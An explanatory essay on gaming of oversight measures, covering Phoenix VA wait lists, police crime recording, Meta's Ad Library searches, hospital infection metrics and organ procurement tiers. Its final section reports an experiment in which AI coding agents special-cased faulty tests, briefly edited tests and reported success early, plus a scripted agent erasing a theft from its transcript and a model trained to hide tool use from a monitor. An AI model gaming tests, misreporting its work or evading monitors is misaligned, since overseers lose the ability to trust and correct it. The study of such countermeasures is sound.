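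After 292 interviews and a review of about a million emails and other files, investigators found no secret list and no coordinated scheme by management. They blamed a confusing measure, poor training, miscommunication and bad habits that had long been common across the VA. This doesn't contradict the 2014 finding that senior managers knew about the unofficial lists and improper scheduling, because managers can tolerate a practice without organising it. But a lack of incriminating emails is weak evidence about instructions given aloud, and some clerks described phone calls and staff meetings.

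At least one large omission was probably an accident. A single faulty record stopped 1,046 waiting-list entries from reaching the national database for almost a year. As a result, national figures showed fewer than 300 veterans on Phoenix's list instead of about 1,400. A technician thought it unlikely that anyone at the hospital caused the fault deliberately.

In July 2013, before the scandal, an analyst at the hospital called it unethical to celebrate short waits while veterans waited 6 to 20 weeks for someone to create their appointment. Participants in an ethics meeting then recommended publishing the number of people on the list alongside the successes, but the hospital did not.

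### The veterans' data since then

The department removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts in 2014. In an audit required by Congress, VA OIG found that the department did not consistently process referrals on time in the last three months of 2024. The audit did not check whether the records were accurate, so it can't show whether staff still alter dates.

The news site MeriTalk reports that 13 of 15 hospitals in another review lacked key data on calls to specialty clinics, such as how many callers hung up before anyone answered. VA OIG shared this finding with the department in January 2026, but only 19 of 49 clinics planned to change their systems to collect the data. A veteran who gives up on the phone may never enter the waiting-time figures, much like the Phoenix callers whose details stayed in a drawer. Nothing suggests that clinics leave calls uncounted to improve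 their scores. Government Executive (2026) reports that the department doesn't publish the number of appointments, so outsiders can compare average waits but can't tell how many patients they cover.

### Crimes that police did not record

In England and Wales, police normally log a call as an incident, then decide whether to record a crime. Under the national standard, they should record one if the reported events probably amount to a crime in law and no credible evidence contradicts this. Only recorded crimes enter the police figures, so a force can appear to reduce crime by leaving reports as incidents or by cancelling crimes it has recorded.

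In late 2013 a serving London constable, James Patrick, told a parliamentary committee that police were manipulating crime figures. The UK Statistics Authority withdrew its quality mark from the figures in January 2014. The police inspectorate, then called Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, examined all 43 forces and published *Crime-recording: Making the Victim Count* in November 2014.

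The auditors took a sample of reports from the public, decided which crimes police should have recorded, and then looked for them in the crime records. They estimated that police had failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 26% for sexual offences and 33% for violence. The auditors also examined decisions to cancel recorded crimes and found that about a fifth were wrong.

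This method can find a missing crime without anyone admitting to hiding it, but it can't distinguish a deliberate omission from a mistake. The inspectorate found poor supervision and poor knowledge of the rules. In a staff survey, about two in five of those who made recording decisions said that performance and other pressures distorted those decisions. This suggests that targets contributed to the problem, but it doesn't show how many of the 800,000 missing crimes they account for.

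The inspectorate's estimate of the share of reported crimes that police recorded rose from 80.5% in 2014 to 92.4% in 2021/22. If the public had reported the same number of crimes in both years, this change would have raised recorded crime by about 15%. A force that records crime more honestly can therefore seem to be losing control of it, just as Phoenix's score fell when its clerks cleared more of the waiting list.

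### Meta and the searches regulators were using

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lets anyone search the advertisements on its platforms through a database called the Ad Library. Reuters obtained internal documents about how the company managed what regulators found there. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles, including the 31 December 2025 article on the Ad Library.

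In 2024 Japanese regulators were unhappy about the number of scam advertisements, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Meta's staff realised that the regulators were searching its Ad Library as a simple test of how well the company dealt with scams. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find such advertisements, repeatedly ran those searches, and deleted results that looked fraudulent from both the library and Meta's platforms. Within a few months they found fewer than 100 in one week, and none in the last four days of that week. A Japanese legislator publicly noted the improvement, and Japan did not impose the verification requirement.

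Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that removing scam advertisements from the library was not misleading, since Meta removed them from its platforms as well. He said that finding fewer in the library means fewer on the platform, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

Stone is right that the deletions were real enforcement, but they also made the test unreliable. Suppose 10,000 scam advertisements are running and the regulators' usual searches find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 reduces the scams on the platform by 5% and the scams that regulators find by 100%. Fewer results would be good evidence of fewer scams if Meta didn't know the search terms. Once Meta runs the same searches, the results mainly show how thoroughly it has removed the scams those searches find.

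The fall in user reports is more independent evidence, but reports may also fall because people who get no response stop reporting. According to a 2023 document, Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of about 100,000 valid reports a week from users whom fraudsters had messaged.

Meta's staff wrote in the documents that the searches were meant to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a reprint of the same article, also quotes a document about keyword lists for individual countries, meant to "mimic what regulators may search for". Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. The documents are strong evidence that protecting a score was one of the aims, although outsiders can't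 read them in full to see what else the staff discussed.

Meta also changed the library so that searches show only active advertisements by default, which hides those it has already blocked. Its systems now recheck every advertisement that appears in a new search. The recheck catches more scams and removes them from the search results, but advertisements that nobody searches for don't get this second check.

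When Taiwan made verification compulsory, Meta's systems showed the blocked advertisements more often in other countries, and according to a document, the harm would move with them. A regulator in Taiwan would therefore see a real improvement, but one larger than the improvement worldwide.

For another article in the series, a Reuters reporter placed advertisements that promised a 10% weekly return. The advertisements ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 users. A single test can't show how common scams are, but Meta couldn't prepare for this one by copying known searches.

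In December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements nor done enough to reduce it (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention the Ad Library, so it neither confirms nor refutes the account of the searches. Meta can respond before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026) relays an Associated Press report that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings.

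### Who controlled the sample and who noticed

| Case | Who controlled what the check covered | Who exposed the problem | How anyone could count the missing items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix hospital | Clerks and managers at the hospital whose waits it measured | Whistleblowers on the staff | Compare the waiting list with enrolments, referrals and printouts |
| Police | The forces whose crime figures it produced | A constable, then the inspectorate | Trace calls from the public to crime records |
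| Meta | Regulators chose the searches, but Meta learned them and cleaned up the results | Reuters, from internal documents | Search with terms Meta can't predict |

In all three cases, the published figures alone did not show what was missing. At Phoenix and in the police forces, investigators could find the missing items because the public had left traces, such as phone calls or enrolment forms, before the items were held back. Where staff had destroyed those traces, as with the helpline printouts, even investigators with full access could not determine how many items were missing.

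By August 2014 the inspector general had opened investigations at 93 VA sites and found manipulation at many of them. Allegations prompted all 93 investigations, so the results can't show how common manipulation was across the VA. Staff at hospitals where nobody complained might have been more honest, or more afraid to speak. Meta's documents have the same limitation. They describe one company and became public only because Reuters obtained them.

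The police inspectorate could estimate a national rate because it sampled reports from every force, not only those under suspicion. The VA's national audit also went beyond the suspected hospitals, but its 13% is the share of schedulers who reported receiving an improper instruction, not the share of appointments with a false date. Neither figure measures intent. Investigators looked hardest for intent at Phoenix, where they ended up with conflicting accounts from 13 clerks, who said they had followed orders, and five supervisors, who denied giving them.

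## Countermeasures and how they have performed

The simplest countermeasure is to count every item that comes in. The participants in the Phoenix ethics meeting wanted to do a basic form of this by publishing the length of the waiting list next to the hospital's successes.

### Counting every item

A ledger balances intake against outcomes. For any period,

unexplained items = items waiting at the start + new items − checked items − items diverted for a recorded reason − items waiting at the end.

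Suppose a stage starts with nothing waiting and receives 1,000 items. It sends 800 to the check, records a reason for diverting 150 and still holds 30, so 20 have left with no recorded reason. NHS England's balancing equation for the waiting list works the same way.

Totals can also balance by accident. If a hospital records one patient's outcome twice and loses track of another patient, the two errors cancel out. A ledger that lists each patient by a separate number would show one patient with two outcomes and another with none.

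Even that ledger misses items that were never entered in it. In Phoenix, some callers' details stayed on printouts and no clerk added them to the list, so the ledger would still have balanced without them. Items therefore have to be counted before they reach the stage that can hold them back, preferably by someone outside that stage.

A ledger still balances when the recorded reasons for removing items are false. If NHS England set hospitals a target for fewer unreported removals, they could meet it by entering a plausible reason for each removal. Someone has to check a sample of the reasons, as the Chilean authorities did with disability certificates before exemptions from the national test fell.

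Counting diverted items doesn't change what a stage gains by diverting them unless its score also penalizes diversion, as scores that penalize abstention do. No published trial appears to have tested whether counting alone reduces diversion.

### Random checks of diverted items

Checking some of the diverted items at random shows what they contain. How many to check depends on how rare the failures are. In the screening example, 20 ill people were among the 9,500 whom the test had not flagged. If doctors examine a random share f of the 9,500, the chance that they find none of the 20 is about

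(1 − f)^20.

If doctors examine 5% of people, the chance of finding no cases is the 36% given earlier. To bring it below 5%, they have to examine roughly 14%, or about 1,320 people. In the worked example with 1,000 items, 80 of the 200 diverted items are defective, so checking six diverted items gives a better than 95% chance of finding at least one defect. Finding a careful gate's rare mistakes therefore takes far more checks than catching a gate that holds back many bad items.

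Random checks can also deter a stage from diverting bad items. For a stage that weighs average gains against average losses, the condition is

audit rate × penalty > gain.

The penalty must be more than 20 times the gain at a 5% audit rate, but only about seven times the gain at a 14% rate. Both figures double if auditors recognise only half of the bad items they examine.

A convenient way to set the penalty is to weight each audited item by the number of diverted items it represents. A 5% audit of the 200 diverted items covers ten, of which four are defective on average. Counting each of the ten as 20 items gives 120 sound and 80 defective. Adding the 780 sound items that reached the check gives 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, so on average the stage gains nothing by diverting items. Diverting safe items has little effect on its score, so the stage can still do honest triage. The drawback is that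 with only ten audited items, the score typically varies by about 3 percentage points from one audit to the next.

A stage that learns from experience may also never receive the penalty. If it diverts ten bad items and auditors have a 5% chance of checking each one, they will check none of them about 60% of the time. Deterrence also fails if the stage can predict which items auditors will choose, as Meta could when it learned the regulators' search terms.

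There is little evidence that audits deter diversion. Police crime recording improved after the inspectorate's 2014 audit, which is consistent with deterrence, but the public scandal could have had the same effect.

There is better evidence that random checks can measure a gate's errors. *First results of a national deployment* (Catho, Toko and colleagues, 2026) tested software that looks for bloodstream infections among intensive-care patients in six Swiss hospital networks. Some of these infections come from a central line, a tube that doctors place in a large vein. The researchers drew 407 positive blood cultures (samples in which the laboratory had grown microbes) at random, regardless of how the software had classified them. They added 174 that the software had attributed to central lines. Specialists then classified the cultures without knowing the software's results.

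The software's sensitivity for central-line infections was 86.5%. If the researchers simply pooled the two samples, that figure is somewhat too high, because the second sample contained only cases the software had flagged. The sampling also began with positive cultures, so it could not detect infections in patients whose blood was never tested.

### Infections that nobody tests for

American hospitals can lose Medicare money if too many of their patients catch certain infections. A central-line infection counts only if a laboratory test finds microbes in the patient's blood, so a hospital can lower its reported rate by taking fewer blood cultures. *Diagnostic stewardship to improve patient outcomes and healthcare-associated infection (HAI) metrics* (Singh, Claeys and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 16 children's intensive care units in which those that took cultures more aggressively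 reported higher infection rates.

Specialists suspect that hospitals exploit such rules. *Perceptions of Health Care–Associated Infection Metrics by Infection Control Experts* (Schrank, Branch-Elliman and colleagues, 2023) reports a late-2019 survey of infection-control experts, most of them hospital epidemiologists, with answers from 43 of 71 institutions. It found that 84% believed hospitals or their staff intentionally game publicly reported infection rates. The central-line measure was thought open to manipulation by 67%, and the same share ranked it among the most important for improving care. The survey records beliefs about hospitals in general, so an expert who had heard of only one bad case could have agreed that hospitals game their rates.

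Taking fewer cultures can also benefit patients, because samples can pick up microbes that are not causing an infection, and these false alarms lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Singh, Claeys and colleagues describe a study that helped doctors in 14 children's intensive care units decide when a culture was worthwhile. Cultures fell by 33%, central-line infections by 36% and the use of broad-spectrum antibiotics by 13%, and the researchers found no harm to patients.

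The first two figures can't show whether this was good practice or avoidance, because a hospital that avoided testing to protect its score could report the same numbers. Counted infections per culture fell by only about 5%. If nothing else affected the rate, the cultures that doctors stopped taking had produced counted infections at least as often as those they kept. The other two results favour good practice, because doctors who suspect an infection but avoid testing for it would probably prescribe more antibiotics, and missed infections should eventually harm patients.

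| | Fewer needless cultures | Avoiding cultures to protect the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures taken | Fall | Fall |
| Counted infections | Fall | Fall |
| Broad-spectrum antibiotics | Fall or stay level | Probably rise |
| Harm from missed infections | No increase | Possible increase |

Singh, Claeys and colleagues list ways hospitals could avoid counting urinary infections from catheters. Staff might wait until a catheter has been out for 48 hours before testing, start antibiotics before testing to make a negative culture more likely, or test everyone on admission so that later infections appear to have come from outside the hospital. In 2015 federal agencies warned hospitals about anecdotal reports of systematic under-testing and over-testing. For central lines, however, the review calls such practices mostly theoretical, a more cautious judgement than the surveyed experts gave.

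Changing the definition of an infection can change reported rates just as much. When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention revised its definition of catheter-related urinary infections in 2015, reportable cases fell by more than 40%. A hospital's rate can therefore improve without any change in testing or care.

Some specialists want to replace the central-line measure with a broader one, which would count every culture that grows harmful bacteria or fungi if it was taken on or after the fourth day in hospital. *Hospital onset bacteremia and fungemia should be a pay-for performance measure* (Schrank and Madaline, 2025) sets out the arguments on both sides. Reviewers currently look for another source of an infection before they attribute it to the central line, which leaves room for bias, and several statewide studies found marked underreporting. Software can calculate the broader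 measure from just the admission date and the laboratory result. The measure would also cover infections that existing ones miss, such as those from ordinary drips in the arm.

The main objection to the broader measure is that it counts many infections hospitals can't prevent. Reviewers in one study judged 36% of them preventable, and only 19% very likely so. Hospitals that treat many patients with weak immune systems would look worse through no fault of their own. Opponents also fear that hospitals will neglect central lines if the measure specific to those lines disappears.

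The broader measure makes reclassification harder, but it still rewards not testing. A hospital could skip cultures, draw too little blood, give antibiotics first, or take the culture on day three, when a positive result would not count. Schrank and Madaline therefore recommend that hospitals report how many cultures they take alongside the infection rate, and that neither figure affect payment until there are benchmarks for both. They also want to keep the central-line measure for now. Reporting the number of cultures would expose a hospital that stopped testing. A hospital could still keep that number up by testing patients who are unlikely to be infected, so auditors would also need to look at who gets tested.

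### Taking the denominator away from the measured party

A hospital controls whether a culture is taken, but regulators can sometimes get part of a score from someone other than the organisation being scored. In the United States, each organ procurement organisation recovers organs from deceased donors in its own territory. These organisations used to report their own counts of eligible donors, which the regulator compared with the number of actual donors.

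Under the older definition, an eligible death was the death of a brain-dead patient aged up to 70 without certain infections, cancers or other excluding conditions. *Breakdown in the Organ Donation Process and Its Effect on Organ Availability* (2015), a study of an organisation serving western Pennsylvania and most of West Virginia, identified these deaths from records that coordinators entered in the organisation's own system. If an organisation has 100 eligible deaths and 70 donors, and staff reclassify ten of the 30 missed donors as medically unsuitable, its donation rate rises from 70% to 78% with no additional transplants.

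In December 2020 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) replaced this count with data from death certificates. *Population Characteristics and Organ Procurement Organization Performance Metrics* explains that the new denominator is the number of people aged 75 or younger who died in hospital of a cause consistent with organ donation. The donation rate is the number of donors divided by the number of these deaths. CMS also calculates an age-adjusted transplant rate from the number of organs transplanted.

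The two kinds of denominator can give opposite trends. *Organ retrieval and collection of health information for donation* compares both for six organisations between 2015 and 2020. Hospitals referred many more patients to these organisations over that period, while the number of relevant deaths stayed flat. Donors therefore fell slightly as a share of referrals but rose as a share of deaths. The organisations' own measure, the share of referrals, made them look worse, so an internal denominator isn't always biased in their favour.

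CMS sorts the organisations into tiers by comparing the upper end of a confidence interval around each rate with the previous year's results. The thresholds below are for the donation rate in 2018.

| Tier | Upper end of the interval | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 11.37%, the start of the previous year's top quarter | Certified for another four years |
| 2 | Between 9.72% and 11.37% | Must compete to keep its territory |
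| 3 | Below 9.72%, the previous year's median | Loses its certification unless it wins an appeal |

Using the upper end protects organisations from bad luck, but it favours small ones. Suppose two organisations both have a donation rate of 10%, one with 500 relevant deaths and the other with 5,000. The upper end is about 12.5% for the small one and 10.7% for the large one, so the small one is in tier 1 and the large one is in tier 2.

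### Results and recertification

CMS (2026) reports that the number of organisations in tier 1 doubled from 15 to 30 between 2021 and 2023, and credits its reforms for the increase. But the rule applied everywhere at once, so there is no untreated group for comparison. The donation rate was already rising before the rule in the six organisations studied earlier.

Part of the improvement may also come from an exception in the rule. A pancreas recovered for research counts as a transplanted organ, and the person it came from counts as a donor even if no other organ is recovered. *Procurement of Pancreatic Tissue for Research From Deceased Donors* (Goldberg, Lahrman and Wadsworth, 2023) reports that research pancreases rose from 4.6 per 100 donors in the 27 months before the rule to 14.0 in the 27 months after. The national rate had been stable, apart from a dip early in the pandemic, until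 it began to climb in the first quarter of 2021. That timing is good evidence that the rule changed behaviour. If 100 donors otherwise provide about 300 transplanted organs, the increase would add roughly 3% to the transplant count.

Goldberg and colleagues suggest that organisations at risk of losing their territory were more likely to do this, but their figures support that only weakly. By early 2023, 16 organisations were recovering at least 20 research pancreases per 100 donors. These were 13 of the 41 organisations in the lower two tiers and 3 of the 15 in tier 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study also could not determine what researchers did with the organs. Some of the extra pancreases may have served useful research, which the exception could have been meant to encourage.

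Death certificates are also an imprecise measure of who could have donated, because they include people with cancers or infections that rule out donation and people who were never on a ventilator. CMS argued that this didn't matter for ranking, because the rates correlated very closely with rates that exclude such cases. Rosenthal (2026), in *Statistical Behavior of the Rank-order and Tiering Metric*, tested this argument by simulating the adjusted rates 10,000 times with a correlation of 0.97. At least two of the 58 organisations changed tier in every simulation, and the median was 11. The changes were concentrated near the tier thresholds. One organisation in San Antonio would have changed tier if its number of potential donors had differed by less than 0.7%.

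Rosenthal concludes that the measure is too unstable for decisions this serious. The simulation supports that for organisations near a threshold, but 16 at the top and three at the bottom almost never changed tier. The adjusted rates aren't a true measure of potential donors either, as Rosenthal acknowledges, so a change of tier doesn't show which result was wrong. CMS has in effect accepted more random error in exchange for a denominator that the organisations can't edit. Reviewing cases individually within a wider band around each threshold would reduce the damage from that error without letting the organisations control the count again.

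Crowell & Moring's *New Federal Guidance for Organ Procurement* (2026) reports that the first certification cycle under the new measures ends in 2026 and that several organ procurement organisations have challenged the rule in court. Their trade association, AOPO (2026), said in April that organisations serving nearly 72% of Americans faced decertification or competition, although these were only about half of all the organisations. Small organisations have an advantage in the tier calculation, which may explain part of that difference. In October, Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* reported that a Florida judge had let a new federal rule for removing poor performers go ahead.

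CMS has not yet used the tiers to remove organisations on a large scale. In March 2026 it said it would act on tiers 2 and 3 only after a further rule on the recertification process took effect. PolicyRisk's *Medicare Tweaks Payment Rules to Boost Organ Transplants* (2025), a web page that also lists later regulations, gives 4 January 2027 as the starting date. The organisations' current agreements expire that month, though CMS can extend them.

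In August 2026 the government moved to decertify Network for Hope, which serves parts of four states including Kentucky, but for a different reason. ABC News' *US moves to shut a Kentucky organ donation group, citing safety failures* (2026) says the group was accused of continuing to plan organ retrieval from patients who had unexpectedly shown signs of life. Neither the donation rate nor the transplant rate measures patient safety, so a better denominator would not have revealed the problem. Mukherjee (2026), in *HHS moves to decertify organ procurement group over patient safety failures*, warns that decertification could disrupt organ donation in the region, which limits in practice how readily a regulator can use its heaviest penalty.

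### Records an AI agent can't edit

For AI agents, the equivalent of an outside denominator is a log that the agent can't change. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested such a log on coding tasks from ImpossibleBench, which an agent can pass only by cheating. The agent worked in a sealed environment while software outside it recorded each action and added a cryptographic signature, so that any later change to the log could be detected. After the agent had finished, hidden tests ran on a copy of its work. The lender's commitment in Confidential Guardian has a similar purpose, because it fixes the model before the audit.

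Of the three Claude models tested, Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. Each time an agent cheated, it wrote code that treated the faulty test's input as a special case. This is tampering rather than diversion, because the run was still checked but gave a false result. The experiment is still relevant because it tests whether oversight deters an agent and whether the agent will admit what it did.

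Ghosh then added a notice to Sonnet's instructions and repeated 60 of the tasks.

| Notice | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript to look for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

Performance on ordinary tasks stayed about the same, at 28 or 29 passes out of 30. In Ghosh's repeat of the comparison, Sonnet cheated on 24 tasks when given no notice and on 6 when told the session was recorded.

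The notices may have worked mainly by making clear what the user wanted. Fear of getting caught doesn't explain these results well, since no notice mentioned a penalty and the most effective one didn't mention an observer. In a further test, Ghosh told Sonnet that the session was recorded but also gave it a command tool that was supposedly unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on only 4 of 60 tasks and never used that tool to write the cheat. If the notices did work mainly by clarifying what the user wanted, the deterrence condition is a poor predictor of this model's behavior, and a plain rule is worth trying before an expensive audit.

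A rule may not be enough when other evidence contradicts it. Despite an explicit ban, most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat that the tests had accepted. The timing of a warning also matters. In Ghosh's main study, 16 of 55 cheats were in the agent's first version of the code, written before it had run any tests, so a warning after the first failure would have come too late to prevent them.

Asking agents what they had done was surprisingly effective at revealing cheating. After each task, Ghosh asked the agent to report what it had changed and anything the user should know, and the agents admitted all 55 cheats in the main study. Before being asked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats, mostly because they wrote no visible text during the tasks. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of concealment, but a user who never asked would still have missed the cheating.

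A language model acting as judge caught all 55 cheats, even when it read only the final report, and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. Fixed rules applied to the signed record caught 27 of the 55. The judge's perfect score on reports depends on agents admitting there that they cheated, so it would probably fall if an agent learned to leave out the admission. But when the judge read the full record, it also caught all 140 cheats that Ghosh had scripted, including some that were heavily disguised.

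The signed record was more useful for events that left no trace in the finished work. In three runs, Sonnet changed a test to make it pass, ran it and then restored the original. In a later trial of 40 runs, five agents reported success before running any tests, although all five corrected their reports before finishing.

Agents in that trial could also edit the transcript that a judge would read, but none of the 40 did, and none appeared to notice that they could. To show the danger, Ghosh scripted an agent that stole a password and then erased the theft from its transcript. A simple program standing in for the judge missed the theft in the edited transcript but found it in a copy stored out of the agent's reach. The copy didn't need a signature to reveal the theft, but a signature matters when someone, including the company that stores the record, might alter it later.

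Ghosh also wrote the signing software, so an independent test would be valuable. The tasks were short, all the agents came from one developer, and only Sonnet received the full set of notices. The judge was also Sonnet, which may make it better at detecting the kind of cheating Sonnet does. Training could also weaken these safeguards. Li and colleagues trained the small Qwen model against a frozen monitor, and the model hid its use of the forbidden tool more often.

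Reviewers need a list of what the agent should have done as well as a log of what it did. If an agent reviewing a set of files leaves some unopened, a signed log of its work contains no false entries. A reviewer would find the unopened files only by comparing the log with a complete file list that the agent didn't write.
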